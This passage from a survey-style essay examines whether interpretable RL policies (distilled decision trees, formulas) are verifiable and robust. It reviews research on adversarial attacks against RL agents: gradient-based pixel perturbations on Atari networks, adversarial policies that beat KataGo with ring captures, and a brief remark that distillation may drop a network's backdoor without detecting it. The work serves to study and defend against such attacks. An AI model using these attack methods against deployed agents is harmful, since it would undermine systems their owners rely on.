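A proof about a distilled tree does not cover the network it was distilled from, so it protects the owner only if the tree chooses the agent's actions. In Toy Pong, the tree lost from a state where the network did not. The network may also lose from states where the tree is safe.

The full Pong tree differs from its network more fundamentally, because the two take different inputs. The network played from the screen image, while the tree's features describe only the ball and the agent's own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues later found that DQN agents in Pong relied on the enemy's paddle. The tree cannot have this fault, because it receives no information about the enemy. The network it was trained to imitate was also a DQN agent and may well have had the fault, although nobody tested that network. If it did, reading or verifying the tree would not have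 revealed the problem.

VIPER's weighting adds to the difference between the tree and the network, since it deliberately tolerates disagreement in states where, by the network's own estimates, mistakes do little harm. States that never come up in the recorded games have no influence on the tree. If a network contains a backdoor whose trigger does not appear during distillation, the tree will probably lack the planted behaviour, so distillation may remove a backdoor but is a poor way to detect one.

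Similar scores do not show that two policies act alike. A tree that agrees with its network in 99% of states still makes two or three different choices in a 250-step game, and each may lead to states that the network would not have reached. In harder tasks, the scores differ too. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. In Walker2d, which has a two-legged robot, the scores were 1,815 and 3,917. A larger tree can narrow the gap. VIPER's tree for an earlier HalfCheetah network had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, against the network's 4,189. In a spacecraft-landing task, the 2026 paper's tree scored 233 and its network 149. The higher score helps an owner who wants to use the tree, but it also means that the tree is a misleading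 description of the network.

To transfer a proof from the tree to the network, one would have to prove that both take the same action in every state the proof covers. This requires verifying the network, the difficult step that the tree was supposed to avoid.

### Trees trained without a network to copy

Training the tree directly by reinforcement learning removes the problem of fidelity, because the policy people read is the one that learned the task. This is difficult because training usually works by small adjustments, and a slight change to a threshold tends to change either no actions or many at once.

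*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a method called SYMPOL. The agent always acts using a decision tree with hard yes-or-no tests. The program treats each test as a smooth transition only when it calculates how to adjust the tree. A neural network estimates returns during training but is not part of the finished policy. The trees averaged about 50 nodes after redundant branches were removed.

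The scores below are averages over 25 test episodes, and higher is better in every task. The distilled trees come from a simplified version of VIPER, which Marton and colleagues found works about as well as the original for small trees.

| Task | Distilled tree, up to 5 levels | Distilled tree, up to 8 levels | SYMPOL tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 446 | 476 | 500 | 500 |
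| Acrobot | −97 | −75 | −80 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −197 | −150 | −57 | 241 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 97 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −1,251 | −854 | −323 | −191 |

SYMPOL did far better than distillation in Pendulum and about as well as the network in three other tasks. In LunarLander, every small tree failed. The distilled tree that scored 233 on a version of this task was allowed up to 1,024 leaves, which suggests that the small trees had too few leaves for a good policy, although the two experiments used different teacher networks.

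Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, present a different method, DTPO. It runs the current tree for 10,000 steps, calculates how the probability of each action should shift, and fits a completely new tree to the shifted probabilities. If the new tree is no better by the training measure, DTPO keeps the old one. They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree, and neither method was better on all of them.

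VIPER trains a tree to copy a teacher network, so its results depended heavily on how well the teacher did the task. In a task where the agent crosses a three-dimensional grid and may vanish at any cell, the DQN teacher and VIPER's tree both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3. On a large frozen lake with holes in the ice, the DQN teacher did well, and VIPER scored 0.62 to DTPO's 0.15.

Direct training can also fail on very simple problems. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) study a version in which the agent builds the tree by choosing at each step whether to test a feature or to act. Its choices form a tree only if they depend solely on the test results so far, so the agent has to learn with most of the state hidden. On a grid with four cells, where a tree with a single test is optimal, a standard learning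 algorithm found that tree in 3% of runs. Without the restriction, it found an optimal policy in 50%. They recommend either imitation or methods that fix the shape of the tree in advance, among which they count SYMPOL and DTPO.

When direct training works, findings about the tree apply to the agent itself. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a small grid containing lava, with the goal always in the top right corner. The tree's tests kept an empty square on the agent's left and kept the agent out of the lava, but the agent had learned to follow the wall rather than look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did the neural networks they tried. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree reached the goal. As in Pong, reading the policy led the researchers to the test that confirmed the fault.

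### How large a tree people can read

The trees in these experiments range from three nodes to nearly ten thousand, and researchers disagree about how large a tree a person can interpret. Marton and colleagues call their trees of about 50 nodes small and interpretable. Vos and Verwer say that a 29-node tree that swings a pole upright and balances it may be too large to interpret exactly. They still found that its branches for a cart on the far left mirror those for a cart on the far right.

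VIPER's Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves. If it is evenly balanced, a single decision takes about nine tests, which anyone can work through. The tree as a whole is hardly readable, because a reader would have to keep track of all 385 leaves to know what the policy does in general, but a computer can verify it in seconds.

Kohler and colleagues (2025) measure the two kinds of effort separately. They use the time a computer takes to make one decision as a proxy for the effort of working it out by hand, and the size of the program file as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as plain Python code that does one operation at a time, because fast array calculations otherwise hid the difference between small and large policies of the same type.

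The two measures gave different rankings. Decision trees were simpler than neural networks when measured by time per decision, but a small network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by file size. No type of policy had the best balance of score and simplicity in every environment. A tree did best in Pong and a small network did best in LunarLander. In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 features, none of the simple policies reached the target score.

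These measures take little enough computation to apply to some 40,000 policies, but they don't account for what the features mean. A tree that tests "Feature 12" would score about the same as one that tests the height of the ball. Kohler and colleagues show that their results agree with earlier studies of human readers, but their own study had no human participants. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* counts leaves instead and also calls for studies with people. None of these measures shows how many faults a reader would find.

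Kohler and colleagues also object to treating Bastani and colleagues' timings as evidence that trees are more interpretable, because the tree and the network were verified with different software. In their own test, they compared small networks with one another, checking whether any state in a given range could lead to a given action, for example whether a lander close to the ground could ever fire its engine towards the ground. The time to prove that no such state exists rose exponentially as the networks became more complex. Even the largest was much smaller than the networks with two layers of 64 units that Vos and Verwer used for comparison. A policy can therefore be quick to verify without being readable, whether it is a tiny network whose weights mean nothing to a reader or a tree too large for anyone to read in full.

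### Proofs that cover a whole episode

A policy with a perfect score can still lack the property that its owner wants to prove. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Bastani and colleagues trained a network and a tree that both earned the maximum of 200 points, but neither was stable, meaning that it brought the cart and pole to rest at the target. So they distilled a different teacher, a controller from classical control theory that does bring them to rest, into a tree with three nodes. Using an approximation of the physics, they proved this tree stable from any state within 0.03 of the target in every variable. For a cart that moves to the right, they proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps.

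*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies trees by following whole regions of states, and shows how little a check of ten steps can reveal. The program starts with a box that contains every possible starting state and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has a single action. It then uses the equations of motion to move each piece forward by one step, and cuts again. If no piece leaves the safe region, the policy is safe for the number of steps checked. Because a piece often changes shape as it moves, the program encloses it in a slightly larger box. This can cause false alarms, but a verdict of "safe" is still a proof.

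They trained 21 CartPole trees with VIPER and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of the trees, they found starting states from which the policy fails. Many of these trees performed poorly anyway, but three averaged at least 490 points out of 500. One of the three failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 games would have about one chance in 8,000 of catching that fault, but an attacker who can choose the starting state could trigger it deliberately. All three trees and three high-scoring SYMPOL trees passed the ten-step check.

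VESPA then uses the failures to improve the tree. It traces each failing region back to an earlier point in the episode and starts half of the new training episodes from those points. For CartPole, it goes back ten steps, to a point when the pole may still be recoverable. After each round, it verifies the new tree and keeps it only if it does at least as well. In CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The average score fell from 496 to 423, possibly because the new training episodes ended at step 200 while the score counts 500 steps.

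None of the CartPole runs reached a proof for all 200 steps, even though CartPole has just four features and the trees had at most seven levels. This was mostly because the computer ran out of memory. If every box split in two at every step, there would be more than a million boxes after 20 steps. The program discards duplicates and boxes that lie inside others with the same action, but this only delays the problem.

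The results were better in MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. According to König and colleagues, earlier proofs for this task, including work on neural networks, covered only 15–30% of the starting positions. But the same procedure without the failing states succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so much of the improvement came from further training and keeping only the trees that did better in verification.

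This kind of retraining doesn't require anyone to read the policy, and it may change any part of a tree, whereas the change in toy Pong only added one node. König and colleagues cite several methods that use failures found by a verifier to repair neural networks. Trees have an advantage here because their boundaries run parallel to the feature axes, which makes their regions easier to calculate than a network's.

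The episode-long proofs in both papers assume that the policy receives the true state at every step. An attacker who alters observations breaks this assumption, and the ε calculation covers altered observations for only one decision. A proof against such an attacker would have to show that the policy stays safe under every possible sequence of disturbances within the attacker's budget. Every state within ε of a boundary could then lead to more than one action, so the number of regions would grow even faster. Neither paper includes such a proof. The proofs in both papers also rely on known equations of motion, and a proof for one pole does not carry over to a longer or heavier one.

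## Why an understood policy can still be fragile

Most readable policies come without any proof, and people trust these policies because they can follow them. But robustness depends on a policy's worst outcome over a set of inputs, whether or not anyone understands the policy. A person can understand a policy completely and learn from it that the policy is fragile.

### From following a rule to trusting it

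Anyone who infers that a policy is robust because people understand it needs four statements to be true:

1. A person can work out which action the policy takes in any given state.
2. The person therefore knows how the agent will behave over a whole episode.
3. The person will therefore notice every situation in which the agent does badly.
4. The person can then correct the policy, and the corrected policy is robust.

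A policy written as a short formula or a small decision tree can be easy to understand, but the agent's behaviour over an episode also depends on how the environment responds to each action. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home. Both avoid the rocks and earn the same reward when nobody interferes, but one passes so close to a bomb that a slight change in the agent's direction can send it into the bomb. Seeing this danger requires a map of the environment as well as the agent's rule for turning.

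Noticing every bad situation is harder still. A policy with four features that can each take 100 values has 100 million possible states, and a reader has to judge many that never come up in ordinary play. Even the CartPole tree with at most seven levels of tests failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states.

The rule also doesn't show how close the agent's usual states lie to a boundary. Chen (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Models and Their Applications*, gives an example with ten data points and two yes-or-no tests. One test classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to its threshold that small changes can make every answer wrong. The other classifies seven correctly, and the same changes cannot reduce that number. The tests are equally easy to read, and a designer who looks only at ordinary accuracy would choose the fragile one. Chen also found that, on images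 of handwritten digits, making tree models shallower did much less for robustness than training them to withstand disturbed inputs.

Correcting a policy can also create new weaknesses, since moving a threshold to protect some states exposes others. In programs that play Go, even a well-understood fault has been hard to correct.

### A formula and a network with the same score

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, compared formulas with neural networks on two standard control tasks. In one, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. With θ as the angle from upright, ω as the speed of rotation and a as the motor's force, the pendulum accelerates at

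15 sin θ + 3a

The force is limited to between −2 and 2. When the pendulum is horizontal, gravity contributes 15 to its angular acceleration and the motor at most 6, so the agent often has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The reward at each step is −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001a², so the best possible score is 0.

One of the policies is a formula that Landajuela and colleagues published in 2021:

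a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

Anyone with a calculator can work out what the formula does, and a careful reader will notice that it divides by cos θ, which is zero when the pendulum is horizontal. For a motionless pendulum, the formula gives about −774 at one degree above horizontal and about 760 at one degree below. The limits reduce these to −2 and 2, so an error of two degrees can switch the motor from full force in one direction to full force in the other.

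Cyranka and colleagues changed how the simulator calculates motion, rather than what the agent observes. The simulator moves the pendulum in time steps of 0.05 seconds. The training simulator used a semi-implicit scheme, which updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the angle. An explicit scheme uses the old speed to update the angle. Suppose the angle is 0.50, the speed is 1.0 and the acceleration is 4. The new speed is 1.2 under both schemes, but the new angle is 0.56 under the semi-implicit scheme and 0.55 under the explicit one. Both schemes are standard approximations of the same physics.

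The table shows average returns over 100 episodes.

| Policy | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (training) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s | Explicit, 0.025 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| New formula, tuned by gradients | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |
| New formula, tuned by evolution | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
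| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |

In the training simulator, which used a semi-implicit integration scheme, the published formula and the deep network performed almost equally. Switching to an explicit scheme more than quadrupled the formula's losses, while the network's fell slightly. Halving the time step roughly doubled the network's losses, apparently because the same period then contains twice as many steps. After adjusting for the number of steps, the formula did about as well as the network whenever the scheme stayed semi-implicit.

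Cyranka and colleagues made the two new formulas to check whether dividing by cos θ caused the weakness. They trained a deep network, used an evolutionary search to find formulas that imitate it, and tuned the numbers in those formulas to raise the return. Without the tuning, the average return was only −1,061. The new formulas had the same weakness even though they never divide by a changing quantity.

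### Orbits that never reach the goal

The formulas' averages fall because, from some starting positions, the pendulum never settles. It keeps spinning past the top in a periodic orbit, a sequence of states that repeats exactly. Under the explicit scheme with steps of 0.05 seconds, one such orbit of the published formula takes 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds, per turn. Every step lowers the return by at least 0.64, so the return falls without limit as the episode gets longer. In simulations, orbits like this attract nearby states, so an attacker could stop interfering once the pendulum was close to one.

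A simulation can't prove that an orbit lasts forever, since rounding errors might hide a slow drift. Cyranka and colleagues therefore wrote each orbit as a set of equations, where g stands for one step of the simulator under the formula's control:

x₁ = g(x₀), x₂ = g(x₁), …, x₀ + one full turn = g(x₂₇)

A search program looks for starting states with very low returns. Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated correction, then adjusts all 28 states until the equations almost hold. To show that an exact solution exists nearby, the program calculates with intervals that are certain to contain the true values. Suppose the next correction is at most Y and each later one is at most Z times the one before, with Z below 1. All the corrections together then add up to at most

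Y/(1 − Z)

and an exact orbit lies within that distance. If Y is 10⁻¹⁰ and Z is 0.5, for example, the orbit is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ away.

The proofs for the published formula cover the explicit scheme with 0.05-second steps and both schemes with four step lengths from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds. Shorter steps follow the real motion more closely. At 0.001 seconds, a full turn takes 1.84 seconds under one scheme and 1.87 under the other. This agreement suggests that the orbit is a property of the physics and that the coarse training simulator had hidden it. Cyranka and colleagues also proved that an orbit exists in the training simulator itself for the new formula tuned by gradients, whose average return there was a tolerable −207.

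The search found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network on this task, although the network had bad starting positions too. Over 1,000 steps in the training simulator, the lowest return found was −426 for the deep network, −874 for the published formula, −927 for the small network and −9,870 for one of the two new formulas. A pendulum that hangs straight down without moving receives a reward of −π² per step, which adds up to that last figure. Both new formulas give zero force in that position, because every term contains sin θ or ω. A reader could have found this fault by substituting that one state into the formulas. The published formula avoids it because the 0.27 at the end gives the pendulum a push. The orbits are much harder to find by reading, since they depend on dozens of steps of the formula and the physics together.

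### How far the comparison goes

The other task is harder to interpret. A cart moves along a track to swing a pole upright and keep it there, and higher returns are better. The training simulator used an explicit scheme this time. In it, a formula with up to 21 operations had an average return of 334, a small network 333 and a deep network 383. Under the semi-implicit scheme, they averaged 220, 273 and 381. These averages follow the same pattern as the pendulum's, but the worst cases do not.

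| Policy | Explicit, 0.01 s (training) | Semi-implicit, 0.01 s | Explicit, 0.005 s | Semi-implicit, 0.005 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −29,878 | −41,447 | −8,694 | −11,204 |
| Small network, 25 neurons | −521 | −2,684,697 | −2,344 | −798,442 |
| Deep network | 227 | 307 | −1,182 | −396,075 |

These are the lowest scores the search found over 2,000 steps. With semi-implicit steps of 0.005 seconds, both networks did far worse than the formula. A theorem in the same paper puts the formula's losses at 0.01 seconds about nine times higher than the table does, but even against those higher losses, the small network does much worse than the formula under the semi-implicit scheme.

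The huge numbers come partly from how Cyranka and colleagues set up the search. They removed the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves the track, and they subtracted points for the squared speeds of the cart and pole. In one of the formula's bad runs, the pole stays almost upright while the cart accelerates away. An ordinary episode would soon have ended because the cart left the track. The deep network also has proven periodic orbits on this task, but they are small wobbles with the pole close to upright.

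Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Two small tasks are weak evidence for that, especially as the cartpole worst cases partly contradict it. The tests also changed the simulator but gave every policy accurate observations, so they do not show which policy would better withstand an observation attack. They do show that a readable policy is not necessarily robust, because one failed badly.

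### Do programs cope better with new situations?

Earlier experiments seemed to favour readable policies. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that racing programs crashed less often on unfamiliar tracks than networks trained with DDPG, a method for continuous actions such as steering. It also reports that the programs still had much room to improve at generalising, or performing well outside the training conditions. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says people expect programs to generalise better and calls for further theoretical and empirical studies.

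Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined several of these comparisons. In racing results that Verma and colleagues published in 2018, networks crashed on all four unfamiliar tracks and programs finished them. The programs were also slower on the training tracks, with laps of 1:01 and 2:38 against the networks' 0:54 and 1:49. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that slow driving explained the safe finishes, so they trained networks with a more cautious reward:

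r = βv cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|

Here v is the car's speed, θ the angle between car and track, and d the distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1, so for a car on the centre line, going faster increases the reward only if the car points within 45° of the track's direction. With β = 0.5, the limit is about 27°.

Of 30 networks trained with the cautious reward on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. Ten of those also finished one unfamiliar track, and nine finished the other. On the harder training track, only four of 15 networks succeeded, but those four also finished both of its test tracks. So networks can generalise here too, but most failed in training, whereas all three of the 2018 programs finished.

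In Karel, a set of tasks in which a robot moves around a grid, both the inputs and the design of the network affected the results. The programs perceive only the cells next to the robot. In the earlier comparison, one type of network saw the whole grid and learned to escape small mazes, but it failed completely in mazes of 100 by 100 cells. Another type had the programs' narrow view and a memory of earlier steps, which makes a network harder to train, and it scored only 0.04 out of 1 in the large mazes. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same narrow view and replaced the memory with the robot's last action, so that it could tell going upstairs from going downstairs. This network got a perfect score on the large grids in four of five tasks, compared with two for the programs. A network with such a narrow view can learn to follow the wall, which works in a maze of any size.

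The programs kept some advantages. In a task where a car leaves a tight parking space, two of 30 programs solved every test case and no network did, although the networks solved slightly more cases on average (18% versus 16%). Rajabpour and colleagues also designed a maze with few walls to follow. A search using a language model found a program that solves the maze at any size, while networks succeeded about 10% of the time. That program assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, so the comparison is not entirely even.

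These results help explain why the pendulum formulas had no similar advantage. The formulas and the networks received the same three numbers (cos θ, sin θ and ω), so there were no distracting inputs for a formula to leave out. A designer can limit the inputs of an opaque policy too, and reward it for caution. Even a policy that generalises well may have a rare fatal weakness, because tests on new tracks or larger grids cover only the conditions that the testers chose, and an attacker can look for others.

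### Go programs that keep losing to a trick people understand

In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversarial policies that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that amateurs easily defeat these adversaries. The adversaries win by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which they surround and capture while KataGo fails to detect the threat.

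Human experts learned this cyclic attack and used it to beat KataGo and other leading programs without a computer's help. The attack and the defense against it are simple enough to explain to a beginner. Yet the weakness did not disappear quickly, which suggests that understanding a weakness is not enough to remove it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already started using, added hand-written examples of the ring to the program's training games. Further training raised the original adversary's win rate against the retrained program from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence had taken. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes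 the board differently, and cyclic attacks beat that version too.

The table lists newly trained attackers. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
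| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program. All the attackers could work from the KataGo network's responses to positions they chose, without seeing its weights. The defences had some effect, since most of these win rates are well below 97% and the attacks became harder when KataGo searched more. But each defender learned to beat the rings it had met and remained weak against slightly different ones. To a human player, the differences are minor and do not make the attack much harder to stop.

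An auditor who finds the right feature in a policy's inputs must also check how the policy uses it. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevents it from recapturing. Its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, but it still makes the mistake.

In Go, people understood the exploit but not the network, so the case does not show that a fully readable policy would be as hard to repair. Bastani and colleagues removed a fault in toy Pong by adding one node to a tree, whereas KataGo's developer could not write "count the empty points around a ring" into its network and had to supply examples. Go therefore gives some support to the claim that readable policies are easier to repair, but none of these works offers a readable program that plays Go at KataGo's level. Tseng and colleagues suspect that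 the weakness comes from training a program mainly against itself. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses the attack to test whether a new network design can process information from the whole board.

### Training a network to resist attacks

An owner can also make a policy more robust without understanding it. Adversarial training disturbs a network's inputs while it learns, which teaches it to act well despite the disturbances. Chen and his co-workers described the problem with a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an adversary to the standard mathematical model of an agent's task. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent a nearby state s̄, and the agent chooses its action based on s̄.

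For a DQN agent, their method adds a penalty to the usual training objective at each state:

max over s̄ near s of [max over a ≠ a* of Q(s̄, a) − Q(s̄, a*)]

The action a* is the one the agent chooses without interference. Suppose a* is "up" in Pong, and the worst disturbance lowers the value of "up" to 0.8 and raises that of "stay" to 0.9. The penalty is the difference, 0.1, and the agent switches to "stay". If training lowers the penalty to −0.2, the value of "up" stays at least 0.2 above any other action's under every allowed disturbance. Chen reports that this kind of training made agents significantly more robust to strong white-box attacks, and it doesn't require knowing why the network prefers "up".

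Keeping each action stable does not take account of where the actions lead, as the route past the bomb shows. Liang and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the lowest return that an attacker can force:

Q_w(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′)]

A(s′) contains every action that an attacker could cause in the next state s′ by disturbing the observation within the budget. On the route near the bomb, this set may include a turn towards the bomb, so that route gets a low value and the agent prefers the other one. For a simulated walking robot, this method received 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, with about half the training data.

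Liang and colleagues call the robot's new behaviour more interpretable because it lowers its body instead of hopping on one leg. A person can see why a low stance is stable, but the network that produces it is as opaque as before. When a claim about robustness uses the word "interpretable", an owner needs to check whether the word describes the policy or only the robot's movements.

### What robust training leaves behind

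Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, examined Atari networks trained with the penalty above. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee for changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel, but Korkmaz found smaller changes that altered the agent's action. A correct proof for a state rules out such changes there, so these attacks presumably succeeded in states that no proof covered. The successful changes were more concentrated in low frequencies than those that fool ordinary networks, meaning that they varied more gradually across the screen.

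Korkmaz tested where the networks were sensitive by setting each pixel to zero in turn and measuring how much value the agent lost by acting on the altered image. In RoadRunner, the ordinary network was most sensitive to several rows of pixels in an area the agent cannot visit, and the robustly trained network was sensitive to a column elsewhere. In Freeway, the ordinary network's sensitive pixels followed the agent's path, while the robustly trained network's formed a regular grid.

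Korkmaz also measured how widely the sensitivity was spread across pixels by dividing the sum of the pixels' sensitivities by the square root of the sum of their squares. If n pixels are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect, this ratio equals √n. In Pong, robust training lowered it from 49.8 to 1.95, equivalent to a drop from about 2,480 equally sensitive pixels to about four, out of 7,056. The ratio does not depend on how large the sensitivities are, so it cannot show which network is easier to attack.

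Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used gradients to look for the same kind of weakness. In each state, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the picture most threatens the chosen action. If gᵢ is the gradient in state i, written as a column of numbers with one per pixel, the method averages the products

L = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and finds the eigenvector of L with the largest eigenvalue. This is the single pattern of pixels that best matches the dangerous directions across all n states. Robustly trained networks still had such patterns, but in different places from ordinary ones. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied more from one moment to the next, with sharp peaks. An attacker who can choose when to act could wait for a peak.

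Adversarial training may still be useful. A steep gradient only suggests a weakness, because a successful attack must also stay within its budget and reduce the agent's reward. But a network can pass tests against one kind of disturbance while its fragile features move to places the tests do not cover. Korkmaz adds that, in earlier experiments, robustly trained agents were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to natural changes such as blur and rotation.

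### When clearer maps and robustness arrive together

In one experiment, a training method made a network both easier to explain and harder to attack. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, wanted importance maps that a driver could use in real time. In a driving simulator, maps based on gradients took about 0.002 seconds each but were noisy. Blurring one part of the picture after another gave clearer maps but took almost a second per map, which was too slow for real-time use.

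Their method, DIGR, trains a new network to imitate the old one while matching its gradients to the clearer maps. It minimises

(1/N) Σ M_g(i) + α · D

where N is the number of pixels and D measures how far the new network's action probabilities are from the old one's. M_g(i) is the size of the new network's gradient at pixel i, divided by the largest gradient in the picture. The sum covers only pixels that scored at most 0.1 out of 1 in the slow map. Training therefore pushes the gradients towards zero at pixels that seemed unimportant and leaves the others alone.

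Xing and colleagues tested the maps on a task in which a red agent must pick up a green object. The ordinary gradient map assigned a total importance of 56 to the agent and the object and 278 to the empty floor. After the new training, these totals were 73 and 0. The networks trained this way also kept more of their reward under four kinds of observation attack, in both this task and the driving simulator. Imitation without the gradient penalty helped only slightly, so the penalty produced most of the gain.

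The attacks did not fail because somebody read a map and corrected the policy, since nobody did. A more likely explanation is that both improvements came from the changed gradients. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the network's output changes by approximately

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|)

at most, where the g values are its gradients. Suppose two relevant pixels have gradients of 0.3 each and 100 irrelevant ones have 0.01 each. With ε at 0.1, the attacker can move the output by about 0.16. Without the irrelevant gradients, he can move it by only 0.06. The importance map is a picture of the same gradients, so removing them cleans up the map and weakens the attack at once.

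This explanation has a gap, because DIGR divides every gradient by the largest one. A network could satisfy the penalty by making its important gradients larger instead of its unimportant ones smaller, and Xing and colleagues do not report the total size of the gradients. The four attacks also use gradients to find their disturbances. If training only flattened the gradients close to ordinary pictures, these attacks could fail even though a disturbance that would work existed a little further away. An attack that tries changes without using gradients would help rule this out.

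In Korkmaz's robustly trained networks, the sensitive pixels formed columns and grids with no obvious meaning in the game, which suggests that robustness and clear maps do not have to go together. A more direct test would repeat the DIGR training but apply the same overall reduction in gradients to randomly chosen pixels. If the resulting networks resisted attacks equally well while their maps stayed unreadable, smoother behaviour would explain the gain in robustness. If they resisted attacks less well, that would show that it matters which pixels the network ignores, but not that a person has to be able to read the map.

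## What an attacker gains from a readable policy

Publishing a readable policy so that others can check it also gives it to attackers. An opponent who reads a published rule for Pong can see exactly where "up" changes to "down". However, experiments on networks mostly show that an attacker doesn't need to see or understand a policy to defeat it, although hiding the policy does weaken some attacks. These results weaken the case for keeping readable policies secret, and for considering an opaque network safer because its weights reveal so little.

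### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

If the owner of the Pong agent that followed the enemy's paddle had published its decision tree, a person playing the enemy's side could have learned from it that the agent sets its height by that paddle. Without any training or practice games, he would know to hold the paddle still while the ball travelled towards the agent. When Blüml and colleagues programmed the enemy to behave this way, five of six deep agents went from winning to losing badly. People found the weakness by reading one agent's tree, but it was also present in networks that nobody could read, so keeping those networks' weights secret would not have protected them.

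The argument for openness dates back to at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key, a short secret that its users can easily change. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. It makes sense partly because designs leak, for example when soldiers lose equipment or employees change jobs. Publishing a design also lets many people look for flaws before an enemy does.

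Unlike a cipher, a policy has no key that can be replaced after a leak. The owner of a leaked policy has to train another, and attacks on the old policy may still work on the new one. The owner should therefore assume that the attacker knows the whole policy. This assumption is already part of the formula for robust training, which uses the worst disturbance for the given policy.

Publishing some policies does not make them easier to beat. A rock-paper-scissors player can announce that he picks each option at random with equal probability, and still no opponent can beat him on average. If he announces that he always plays rock, an opponent can win every round by playing paper. Both policies fit in one sentence, so readability does not explain the difference.

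Kerckhoffs's principle requires a policy's owner to judge its security as though the attacker already had the policy, and to treat secrecy as extra protection. It does not require the owner to publish the policy.

### Attacking a network without its weights

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied, among other questions, how much protection secrecy adds. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). For each game, they used DQN and two algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly, A3C and TRPO. They kept up to three of the best agents for each combination of game and algorithm and averaged every result over ten episodes.

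Their main attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same small amount ε:

η = ε · sign(gradient of C)

C measures how far the network is from full confidence in its preferred action. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would weaken that preference. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the agents' scores by at least half in many cases.

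The attack changes each pixel by only a quarter of one grey level, since neighbouring levels in an ordinary 8-bit picture are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. Nobody could see a change this small, but saving the picture in 8-bit format would erase it, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software after the picture arrives.

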